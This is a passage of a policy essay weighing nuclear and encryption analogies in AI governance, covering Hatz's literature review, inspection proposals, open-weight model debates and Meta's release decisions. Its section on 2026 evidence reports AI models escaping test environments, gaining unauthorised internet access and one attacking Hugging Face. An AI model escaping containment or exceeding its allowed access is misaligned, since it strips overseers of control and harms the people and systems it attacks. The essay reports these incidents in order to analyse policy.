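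Other people cite nuclear history as a reason to go faster. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended racing to advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The commission and Wright stressed that the technology gives strategic power to whoever gets it first. People who agree on the nuclear precedent can therefore reach opposite policies by choosing different features of it.

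*The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026), a column in the Rim Country Gazette, reports that Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley and a presidential hopeful, proposed an international AI treaty in 2026 with inspections, modelled on the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has suggested a version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for chips, under which only states with adequate rules at home could possess powerful ones. His idea appears in an essay that two experts published in Foreign Affairs in September 2026 and that Minval Politika carried in Russian translation. The essay also cites company heads such as Elon Musk, who has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Dario Amodei, who has likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that people could turn into weapons.

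### Hatz's review of 43 works

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, wanted to know what scholars do with the nuclear comparison. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" or "IAEA", and followed up their references. She kept works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and that drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, and those that made no recommendations. That gave her 43 works, which she sorted by the problem they address:

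| Problem | What researchers take from nuclear history |
|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Physicists' attempts at secrecy before 1945, and the first plans for international control |
| International security | Deterrence, arms races and the control of scarce inputs |
| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA, arms control treaties and ways of verifying them |
| Safety regulation within a country | Oversight of nuclear power plants, liability for accidents and reporting of incidents |

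Researchers who compare AI to nuclear technology mainly point out that both could transform society, came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and matter to national power. Many base their argument on how great the harm could be. Researchers also list differences: AI is intangible software, it develops faster, private firms lead it, inspectors would find it harder to monitor, and governments don't agree about its dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

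Hatz's central finding is that many of these writers admit the differences and still find the comparison useful, because they want concepts or warnings from it rather than an institution to copy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, for example, borrow the concept of deterrence. Toby Ord looked for warnings in how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project. He concluded that AI developers can't count on secrecy to keep rivals away, and so shouldn't postpone safety research until just before they build a powerful system.

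A third group uses history to widen the range of options under discussion. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international organisation would have controlled fissile raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, but it shows that governments once seriously considered giving up that much sovereignty. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues also conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and they warn that rivals won't regard an AI treaty as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

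The review can't show how many experts find the nuclear comparison useful, because someone who found no lessons for AI in nuclear history would have been unlikely to write a work that met Hatz's criteria. Hatz mentions strong criticisms of the IAEA model in newspapers and magazines, but they are outside her main sample. She also gives examples of each concession without counting how many of the 43 works make it.

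### Whether the concessions count against bias

The differences between AI and nuclear technology that Hatz draws from the research literature are close to the ones critics say supporters of the nuclear comparison ignore. The simplest charge of motivated selection, that researchers hide the awkward differences, is therefore wrong for this literature. The researchers include these differences, and the dispute is about how much weight they deserve.

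But the weight an author gives to a similarity or difference can be motivated too, and a limitation is easy to admit if the recommendation stays the same. Admitting it can even help to build the impartial-looking justification that Kunda describes. What the author changed because of the limitation is more informative. Because inspectors would struggle to verify software, several researchers in Hatz's account proposed tracking chips, while others looked for agreements that depend less on intrusive monitoring. Many concluded that nobody should copy a single existing institution such as the IAEA.

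In most of these examples, the concession changed the kind of control the researchers wanted, but they still wanted some. Someone who sincerely believes the danger is great would behave this way, but so would someone who wanted control from the start. The studies of Vietnam and the Gulf War similarly suggested that analogies may affect how people act more than whether they want to act.

Hatz's defence of the comparison also has a weakness when it is used to support policy. If similarities support the comparison and differences make it more instructive, no discovery about AI could count against it. This is acceptable for historians, who can learn from a bad match. But anyone proposing inspectors for AI must show that AI has the features that made inspections work, and a lesson from the failure of the Baruch Plan does not show that.

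Company heads appear to qualify the nuclear comparison less in public remarks than researchers do in papers. Musk's and Amodei's comparisons, as critics quote them, contain no reservations. According to AI Frontiers, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he feared ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the making of the atomic bomb. In reply, Hassabis recommended an international institution and gave the IAEA as a guide. But critics and journalists choose short, striking quotations, so they may have left out qualifications the speakers made.

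Altman's two texts of May 2023 make a fairer comparison. He accepted limits to the nuclear analogy in OpenAI's post but not in the extinction statement. The statement was only one sentence long, however, and anyone would save reservations for the longer text, whether or not they were being strategic. Length matters less in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, an article that concedes in half a sentence that AI differs from nuclear technology "in many ways" and then turns to the equally high stakes. Testing whether speeches concede less would require comparing speeches and papers of similar length by the same people.

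### The critics' features and the replies

The difference critics raise most often is that AI is general-purpose. AI Frontiers points out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in every sector, most of them commercial. Horowitz and Kahn add that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to build weapons, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons. OpenAI replies in its post that the inspectors would deal only with systems above the threshold. Other advocates would restrict particular military capabilities, or design AI so that inspectors can tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, calls traditional arms control ill-suited to highly capable AI but proposes an "AI cartel" to separate military from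 civilian uses.

A threshold exempts small models, but it can't distinguish good uses of a large one from bad uses. Uranium for power stations usually needs much less enrichment than uranium for bombs, so an inspector can measure the difference. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender or an attacker, and its weights are the same in both cases.

Private ownership is another difference. At a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants began with the fact that states developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, while private firms drive AI research. This is a strong objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons but a weaker one to comparing it with reactors, because in the United States private companies own many nuclear plants and a federal agency inspects them. Some researchers in Hatz's review draw lessons from that system, including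 its rules on who pays after an accident. OpenAI's founders also foresaw companies adopting some of the inspectorate's requirements voluntarily at first, with individual countries enforcing them later. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that the more urgent work on AI is domestic, as it was with nuclear weapons.

Rebecca Gibbons adds a feature that few others discuss, the number of people who make the decision. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that might harm millions, though the harm would come later, through other people's misuse. Gibbons generally criticizes the nuclear analogy but finds it helpful here, because in both cases the public and national leaders worry about one person holding so much power. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the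 president's power to use nuclear weapons first. This part of nuclear history gives advocates a warning and some ideas for reform, but no successful system to imitate.

The Foreign Affairs essay, which Gibbons quotes, argues that nuclear technology has no equivalent to the public release of a general capability that its users can improve. The usual reply is to focus on hardware. Mauricio Baker, who studied how states verified nuclear agreements, argues that verifying an AI treaty may pose no worse problems than inspectors have already handled, if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance. His argument applies to the training of new models but doesn't help with those already public.

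The Foreign Affairs essay, like Vermeer, also notes that AI has had no Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Advocates can reply that a shock helped less than people remember. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recounts that within days of Hiroshima, the editor of a leading American magazine called for a powerful international body to control the bomb. The Baruch Plan followed and failed. States did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, and Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only when both superpowers could destroy each other and saw a common interest in keeping other states from getting the bomb. The lack of a Hiroshima is a good reason to doubt that governments will agree on an AI treaty soon, but it has no bearing on whether they should, and the essay itself says the world must not wait for such a moment.

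Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even a single crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allow that superintelligence might be different, because its first owner could gain a lasting advantage, but they call it an ambiguous and unproven concept. OpenAI's founders were writing only about superintelligence and agreed that the AI of 2023 resembled the internet. The two sides are therefore partly using "AI" to mean different technologies, and much of their disagreement would remain even if they compared the same features.

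Rejecting the nuclear precedent does not necessarily lead to light regulation. One of the models Horowitz and Kahn prefer is the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States.

### How much of the nuclear record inspections explain

The argument for inspections also assumes that inspections worked. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states could have nuclear weapons within a decade. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a more specific forecast by Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, who named eight countries that might acquire the weapons by 1973. Four of the eight (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually did, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not.

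The Foreign Affairs essay gives inspectors little of the credit for ending nuclear weapons programmes. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned theirs under heavy American pressure, which combined security guarantees with the threat of losing military support. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil did so after they became democracies. When a government was determined and could withstand outside pressure, as in India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, the system could do very little to stop it.

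Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) also criticises the nuclear model, but gives a much more favourable account of the inspectors. It calls the IAEA extraordinarily successful at ensuring that civilian material does not reach military programmes, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. The agency discovered several violations and, except in North Korea, helped to reverse them. One of Chatham House's examples was Iran, which it qualified with "thus far". Two years later Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, which suggests that neither government thought inspections were enough.

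These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Inspectors may find a violation they cannot stop, and a superpower has to know about a programme before it can stop it. On that reading, the chokepoint and the inspectors provided information, while Washington and Moscow provided much of the enforcement. An AI inspectorate would need similar backing. The United States and China are the most likely candidates, but each would be inspecting its main competitor, whereas the superpowers had mostly been restraining smaller countries.

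Rim Country Gazette's columnist makes a simpler complaint that advocates treat the nuclear danger as over. Russia has repeatedly threatened to use smaller nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and existing treaties don't regulate such weapons. This complaint is harder to dismiss for advocates who cite eighty years without nuclear war than for those who want only to slow the spread of AI to more countries. The second group can set it aside because stopping the spread of weapons is a different achievement from preventing their use.

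### Evidence of severe harm in 2026

Nearly all of these texts stress the possibility of catastrophe. In 2023 the case for it rested mostly on forecasts, but by the autumn of 2026 there was more evidence. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes how an internal OpenAI model broke out of a test without being told to and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He writes that Anthropic's leading systems can undermine critical infrastructure and have launched attacks from inside a British government institute's test environments. In September OpenAI designated its own model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

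That designation is a company's judgment of what its model could do, not a record of damage. It deserves some weight because a company has good reasons to want its product to look safe, although a frightening label can also advertise how powerful the product is. The designation is hard to reconcile with the founders' 2023 comparison of the AI of the day to the internet. But they never said where their threshold lay, so the designation can't show that a model has crossed it.

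The Foreign Affairs essay is more cautious about the incidents. It notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported models that left their test environments and got unauthorised access to the internet, but adds that no large-scale damage has followed. The incidents make it harder to dismiss loss of control as speculation. They provide much less evidence about whether the worst outcome would resemble a nuclear war, a long series of damaging break-ins or something in between, and the case for acting before any harm occurs depends heavily on which is most likely.

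They also support some of the advocates' proposals better than others. OpenAI had not released the model that attacked Hugging Face, so an inspector at the company might have caught the problem, but a ban on publishing weights would have made no difference. Publication would matter if outsiders could soon run equally capable models. Leicht expects that, unless governments intervene, open models on consumer hardware will eventually pose the risks that only the leading systems pose today. The time that inspections could gain therefore depends on how far open models lag behind the leading systems.

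## What open-weights advocates stress when they invoke encryption and the internet

A few months after OpenAI's founders proposed an international inspectorate, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, gathered more than 1,800 signatures for a very different approach, set out in its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023). The signatories included Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, and Bruce Schneier, whose book on cryptography was at the centre of Karn's case. They believed that public scrutiny makes technology safer, and warned that hasty regulation can concentrate power in a few companies. They conceded that malicious people can abuse open models, but replied that people abuse proprietary technology too. They appealed to history twice but named no earlier technology, so readers can't check whether the history fits.

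Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did name one in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). Large computer companies once sold their own closed versions of the operating system Unix, and the free alternative, Linux, eventually overtook them. He expected AI to develop the same way. He also mentioned computing power, but not as a chokepoint. If everyone has similar models, he argued, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to hold bad actors in check. (A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, as Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, reported.)

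In early 2024 NTIA asked the public how the US government should treat open weights. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, urged "great caution" about regulating their publication. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) stressed competition and the First Amendment's limits on government. In its report that July, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out later, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

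The argument intensified again in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled a powerful model, Kimi K3, and promised to publish its weights. US officials were considering limits on Chinese open models. On 24 July, 25 companies and groups signed the industry letter on open weights, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. The signatories stressed access, competition, customers' control over their own systems, and defence against hackers. Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that they didn't mention China or Moonshot.

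| Text | Precedent | Stressed | Conceded | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's statement, 2023 | None named | Scrutiny, competition | Malicious people can abuse open models | Recall after release |
| Zuckerberg, 2024 | Linux and Unix | Scrutiny, customers' control, the balance of computing power | Bad actors will have the models too | Recall after release |
| Industry letter, 2026 | Open-source software | Access, competition, customers' control, cyber defence | Developers lose control of weights they release | Biological weapons |

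The letter's signatories count avoiding the cost of training as a benefit of openness, because a start-up can build on a published model "without training one from scratch", but Hinton regards this saving as the danger.

Neither Mozilla's statement nor the industry letter mentions encryption. That precedent is more common among civil-liberties groups and individual writers. One of them is the blogger Tom Bedor. Bedor (2026), in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, describes open-source software as the foundation of all commercial software. He then turns to encryption to show that governments can hardly suppress open software, and adds that courts eventually ruled the publication of encryption code to be protected speech. (The appeal ruling in Bernstein's case, the best known of these, has no force as precedent.)

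Writers often run together three arguments that need different evidence:

- Code spreads whatever the law says, so restrictions will fail. The precedent is the export control of encryption.
- Publishing code is speech, so restrictions are unconstitutional. The precedents are the rulings in Bernstein's and Junger's cases.
- Many people can inspect an open system and repair its faults, so restrictions make AI less safe. The precedent is open-source software such as Linux.

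Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. For example, a court may protect a program that is full of security holes, and a dangerous program may spread as easily as a safe one.

### Whether models spread regardless of the law

Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP in 1991, and the US government opened a criminal investigation of him. The program spread around the world anyway. Bedor's other example is SSL, which Netscape developed to protect web traffic. The government let the company export only a weakened version, and many Americans used that version because it was easier to get.

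The SSL controls backfired, as Bedor argues. But they also changed what ordinary people had on their computers, so the precedent supports only the narrower claim that determined users will get the software.

For AI, the claim that code spreads could refer to copies of a finished model or to the ability to make a new one. Copies of a published model spread much as PGP did. According to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so running it requires a powerful server, but anyone with the storage can download it. Export controls on chips don't prevent this copying. A forum post, *The Open Weight Paradox*, likens them to guarding a factory "while the blueprints are posted online". The comparison understates the problem, because people who download the weights get a finished model rather than blueprints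 they would still need a factory to use.

Open-weights advocates argue that banning downloads of a published model would achieve little, because no law can retrieve the copies. Safety advocates use the same fact to argue for caution before publication, since the decision to publish is the last chance to prevent misuse. To show that this caution is pointless too, open-weights advocates must also argue that somebody else would soon publish an equally capable model.

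Encryption is a poor guide to that claim because one programmer could write PGP on an ordinary computer. Training a leading model takes scarce chips and a lot of money, so the supply of new open models depends on a fairly small number of companies. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that even Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. Governments can also pressure such companies. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese technology firms on a trade blacklist, and that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models.

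Bedor replies that many other companies have reasons to publish models. Nvidia wants people to run AI on its chips, start-ups hope to sell services around free models, and Google and Meta might release models to undercut a rival's product. These incentives make it unlikely that open models would disappear if China stopped publishing them. But his examples are mostly American companies, which the US government can regulate more easily than it could regulate every programmer who knew how to write encryption.

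### How far open models lag behind

The lag is the time between when a closed model reaches a level of ability and when an open model does. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that two Chinese open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

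Kimi K3 scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, but its cyber abilities were far behind theirs in an independent British test, and its mathematics was weaker too. An advocate can therefore call K3 nearly level with the best closed models or well behind them, depending on which test they cite.

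Both camps can also use the same number. What they infer from it depends on what they already believe about controls:

| | Open-weights advocates can argue | Safety advocates can argue |
|---|---|---|
| The lag is short | Restricting one country's open models achieves little, because equivalents soon appear | Dangerous abilities will soon be beyond anyone's control, so governments must act early |
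| The lag is long | Open models aren't the dangerous ones, so leave them alone | Controls are working and buy valuable time |

None of these arguments is unreasonable, but knowing that the lag is four months isn't enough to decide between them. Deciding would require comparing it with the lag under different rules, which nobody has observed. The United States had limited chip exports to China for years before Epoch made its estimate. Without those limits, the lag might have been four weeks, or it might still have been four months.

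How open developers keep up also matters. White House officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware and of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training K3 on Fable's outputs. Moonshot had not publicly responded when Digital Trends reported the accusations. The Decoder notes that distillation could explain why K3 does better on benchmarks than on cyber tasks. If the officials are right, open models catch up as quickly as they do partly by using closed models and American chips, and stricter enforcement might lengthen the lag. Enforcement would have less effect if K3's performance comes mainly from Moonshot's own research.

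How much a four-month delay helps also depends on the threat. Software companies can often fix a flaw within four months of learning about it, so the delay could help defenders a great deal in cybersecurity. If Amodei is right that defence takes years in biology, the delay would hardly help there, and keeping a dangerous biological capability from the public would require controls that last much longer.

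### Whether model weights are speech

The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned in a joint comment to NTIA that courts might find First Amendment problems with export controls on weights. They cited the rulings that treated source code as speech. Rozenshtein replied in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that those rulings don't extend to weights.

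Rozenshtein, a law professor who generally supports open models, starts from the judges' reason for protecting source code, which was that programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are billions of numbers that people use mainly to make a computer run a model. To illustrate, he prints a short program that defines a toy model, followed by the model's weights. Anyone with a basic knowledge of the programming language can follow the program, but even a skilled engineer can't understand the weights by reading them. They resemble object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. In Bernstein's case, Patel had suggested that object code was also protected language, but the appeal judges declined to go that far.

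He also borrows an argument from another legal scholar, Orin Kerr, that a new padlock isn't speech even if the best way to explain it is to hand it to someone. If that made it speech, every object would count as speech about itself.

A supporter of protection could reply that weights are scientific data, which is also unreadable in raw form. Rozenshtein answers that people mostly use weights to run the model, not to describe the world. This is true of most downloads, but researchers also study weights to learn how models work and publish them so that others can check their results. A university lab that releases a small model with a paper therefore has a better claim to protection than a company distributing a product, even if the two files look alike.

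Others start from what the models produce. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) argues that such regulations should face strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a government to pass. The paper relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the same year in which the majority treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as a form of editorial judgment. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, makes a similar point in a passage quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. He thinks the phrase "code is speech" is no longer enough, but that the technology's being a large *language* model should count for a lot.

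An argument based on a model's outputs works better against a rule that stops people from using the model than against one that stops a company from publishing its weights. Most people use AI through a company's servers and never need the weights. Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using models at all, just as the government couldn't ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. He also accepts that someone might publish weights to protest regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, though the government could still win.

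Open-weights advocates aren't the only people who make the speech argument. Ball wants lawyers to establish that creating, distributing and using advanced AI is protected expression, but he has called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape".

The closest appeals court ruling since Rozenshtein's article concerns guns. New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone but licensed gun manufacturers digital files for 3D-printing guns. Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), three Third Circuit judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, unanimously ruled against the company on 12 February. They agreed that the First Amendment can cover computer code but held that the company had not pleaded facts showing that its own files were expressive, according to Bearing Arms' *Third Circuit* (2026),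 an article on a gun-rights website.

The judges did not rule on model weights, but their approach would make it hard to rely on the slogan alone. A developer in their region would have to explain who reads the weights and what those readers learn. In August the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) argue in their petition that appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code, and they ask whether communicative code needs any further sign of expressiveness to be covered.

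According to EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), a federal judge found that the Defense Department violated the First Amendment by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. The protected speech was Anthropic's statement that it would not let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of people in the United States, so the ruling did not decide whether a model itself is protected speech.

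The government may be able to restrict weights even if they are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that the source code for a program that unlocked DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) warns of unprecedented catastrophic risks, yet finds that the Constitution places significant constraints on licensing models. The speech argument therefore affects how strong a justification an American government needs. It doesn't establish whether publishing a particular model is wise, and it has no legal force in other countries.

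### Whether outsiders can inspect a model

Open-source software becomes safer when someone reads the code and notices a flaw, someone writes a correction, and users install it. Public access makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. OpenSSL, one of R Street's examples of open software that helped America lead, contained a serious flaw called Heartbleed for about two years before researchers found it in 2014, even though anyone could have read the code.

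With weights, the first step is already different, because nobody can find a flaw by reading them. The material that would explain them is often missing too. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* explains that developers of open-source models also disclose information about the training data and the code that produced the weights, while developers of open-weight models may publish only the weights. Moonshot, for example, didn't release all of K3's training data. The signatories of the industry letter cite the success of open-source software, but they are defending open weights. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) doubt that open-weight models deliver as much accountability and innovation as their enthusiasts claim.

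Outsiders can still learn a lot from a model's weights, though the work is closer to testing a device than to reading a program. They can run as many tests as they like without asking the developer, measure what happens inside the model as it answers, retrain it, and remove its safeguards to see what it could do without them.

The Clipper Chip is a better precedent for that kind of inspection than Linux. The government kept the chip's encryption method secret, but in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to encrypt messages while defeating the key escrow. He did this without seeing the method, by experimenting with a device that used the same system. His work supports the view that outside testers catch mistakes that developers miss. But the government had supplied the test device, so his work also shows that outsiders can test a closed system when its owner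 cooperates. Open weights remove the need for that cooperation, which is valuable if developers turn critics away.

The bigger difference is in how flaws get fixed. A flaw in a web browser endangers its user, who therefore wants the fix. If a model can help someone build a weapon, the danger is to other people, and a user who wants a weapon will keep the old copy. Public inspection of open models should therefore work well for faults that hurt their users, such as wrong answers or a hidden means of stealing data, but much less well for deliberate misuse.

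Amodei disagrees with the letter's signatories on this point. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, he accepts that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but not that they make safeguards easier to develop. He also doubts that broad access generally helps defenders more than attackers.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave open-weights advocates good evidence for the letter's claim that defenders need capable models. Hugging Face first tried to use a leading commercial model in its response, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so it turned to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model. The incident has little to do with inspection, because nobody at Hugging Face had to examine GLM's weights. Closed developers could offer vetted defenders a less restricted version of their models, but a company in the middle of an attack may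 not have time to apply for one.

### Recall, scale of harm and marginal risk

The industry letter's signatories admit that developers lose control of weights after release and call this a real risk, but they could also have called it a benefit. When Anthropic shut down two of its models for 18 days in June 2026, its customers lost access to them. If those customers had been running downloaded models, neither the developer nor the Commerce Department could have switched them off. People who want protection from a supplier or a government value this permanence because released weights can't be withdrawn, which is also why safety advocates fear it.

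Amodei's July statement partly combines the two views. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. In the longer text reprinted in *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (Davison, 2026), Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Coin Center reasons the same way about the Clipper Chip. Yet Amodei also wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. An open model would have to be tested before publication, since a failed test afterwards would change nothing.

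The encryption precedent is weakest on scale of harm. Encryption can help criminals do serious damage by hiding their messages, but it doesn't supply the means of attack, whereas a capable model might. Bedor's history of PGP and SSL doesn't address this difference, because it is about how software spreads, not what people can do with it.

Many open-weights advocates reply by asking about marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people could already do without it. If a textbook, a search engine or an older model gives the same help, publishing the new model adds little danger. Zuckerberg used this test in 2024 when he argued for comparing a model's answers with what people can quickly find online. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst names a specific threat, describes the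 existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. NTIA also used marginal risk in its report.

The test is a useful check on both camps because it stops safety advocates from blaming open models for dangers that exist anyway, and it can reveal a real danger if the evidence points to one. But its result depends on the baseline, and choosing a baseline is another way of choosing the points of comparison. An open model with removable safeguards may add a lot of risk compared with a closed model that refuses dangerous requests, but it may add almost none compared with last month's open model.

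In a made-up example, suppose a novice with a search engine has a 2 percent chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. Developers then publish five open models in turn, each raising the chance by one percentage point, to a final 7 percent. A rule that blocks any model adding more than 1.5 points to what is already public would allow all five, even though together they make success three and a half times as likely. If the rule instead measured every increase from the search engine baseline, it would block the second model, which brings the total increase to 2 points.

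Open-weights advocates sensibly reply that once four models are public, nobody can recall them, and blocking the fifth prevents only one point of extra risk while denying everyone its benefits. This reasoning is sound for the fifth model alone but a poor basis for a rule covering the whole series, because each release lowers the apparent risk of the next. The same problem affects the argument that somebody else would soon publish a similar model, since every developer can say this about the others.

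The two camps also disagree about what should count as evidence. The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for real harm is reasonable when the damage is small enough to learn from, as it often is with faulty software, but a pandemic would already be a catastrophe by the time it served as evidence. A laboratory trial that compares novices who use a model with novices who have only a search engine could supply evidence earlier, without hurting anyone. But the result would depend on the choice of comparison group. If every new trial gives that group the latest open model, each trial could show a small marginal risk while the total risk grows.

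## Motive or belief? Changes of position, interests and expert surveys

Each camp's texts show which features it stresses, but not why its members chose them. Their reasons are easier to judge by whether they keep or drop a point of comparison when something changes, such as a company's business, their audience or the evidence about AI.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a company begins to earn money from open models instead of closed ones, and nobody has learned anything new about how dangerous the models are. We would expect executives who chose points of comparison to suit the company to talk less about catastrophe and more about competition, and executives who said what they believed to keep saying it. If new evidence appeared while the company's interests stayed the same, we would expect only the sincere executives to change what they say.

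| Event | Motivated selection | Strategic selection | Sincere belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests change, facts don't | The person stresses new dimensions, and may think they always mattered | The person stresses new dimensions in public, but private papers may differ | No change |
| The audience changes | Little change | The person stresses whatever suits the new audience | Little change |
| Evidence goes against the person's interest | Slow, reluctant change | The person avoids mentioning it | Change in line with the evidence |
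| The position becomes costly | The person finds reasons to give it up | The person drops it when it stops being useful | The person keeps it |

Motive can rarely be separated cleanly from belief, because interests and facts often change together. A developer that has just built a much stronger model has a new reason to fear publishing it and also a new reason to sell access to it.

A profitable opinion is therefore weak evidence of bias. An observer might start by thinking an executive is equally likely to be self-interested or sincere. The observer might also expect nine in ten self-interested executives to take the profitable position, and six in ten sincere ones, since sincere people often work where their views are welcome. If the executive takes the profitable position, the probability of self-interest rises only from 50 to 60 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.75). If the executive takes the costly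 position, it falls to 20 percent (0.05 ÷ 0.25). These numbers are invented, but they show why costly positions deserve the most attention.

### Meta's three changes of course

When Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, one reason he gave was that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models. He was more cautious in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* on 30 July 2025. He still wanted the benefits shared as broadly as possible, but he expected "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Bellan (2025) took this as a sign that the company was changing its release policy, in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*.

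Meta's release practice changed on 8 April 2026, when it announced Muse Spark, its first model since Llama 4 a year earlier. Willison (2026) noted in *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* that Meta was hosting the model and had not released the weights. People could use it in Meta's own products, but Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) offered direct access only as a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this was more restrictive than the terms of Meta's rivals, who sell access to their closed models. Meta said, however, that it hoped to open-source later versions.

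Four months later, on 10 August, Meta returned to publishing weights with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a laptop. Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC* reports that Meta distilled Glimmer from a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, and promised to publish that model's weights too. In an accompanying essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg attacked the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe.

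| Date | Meta's position | What had changed in AI | What had changed for Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Care about what to publish | Models had become more capable | Llama 4 had done badly, and Meta had formed an expensive new research team |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark closed | Models had improved again | Meta had a competitive model and partners who wanted access |
| August 2026 | Glimmer open, Muse Spark 1.2 promised | Models had improved again, and several had been involved in cyber incidents | Chinese open models were strong, and businesses wanted cheaper AI |

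The innocent explanation is that Zuckerberg became more careful as AI became more capable, which fits his position in July 2025 well. Someone following the evidence would not treat publishing a model that sometimes writes bad code the same way as publishing one that might help a criminal break into a bank.

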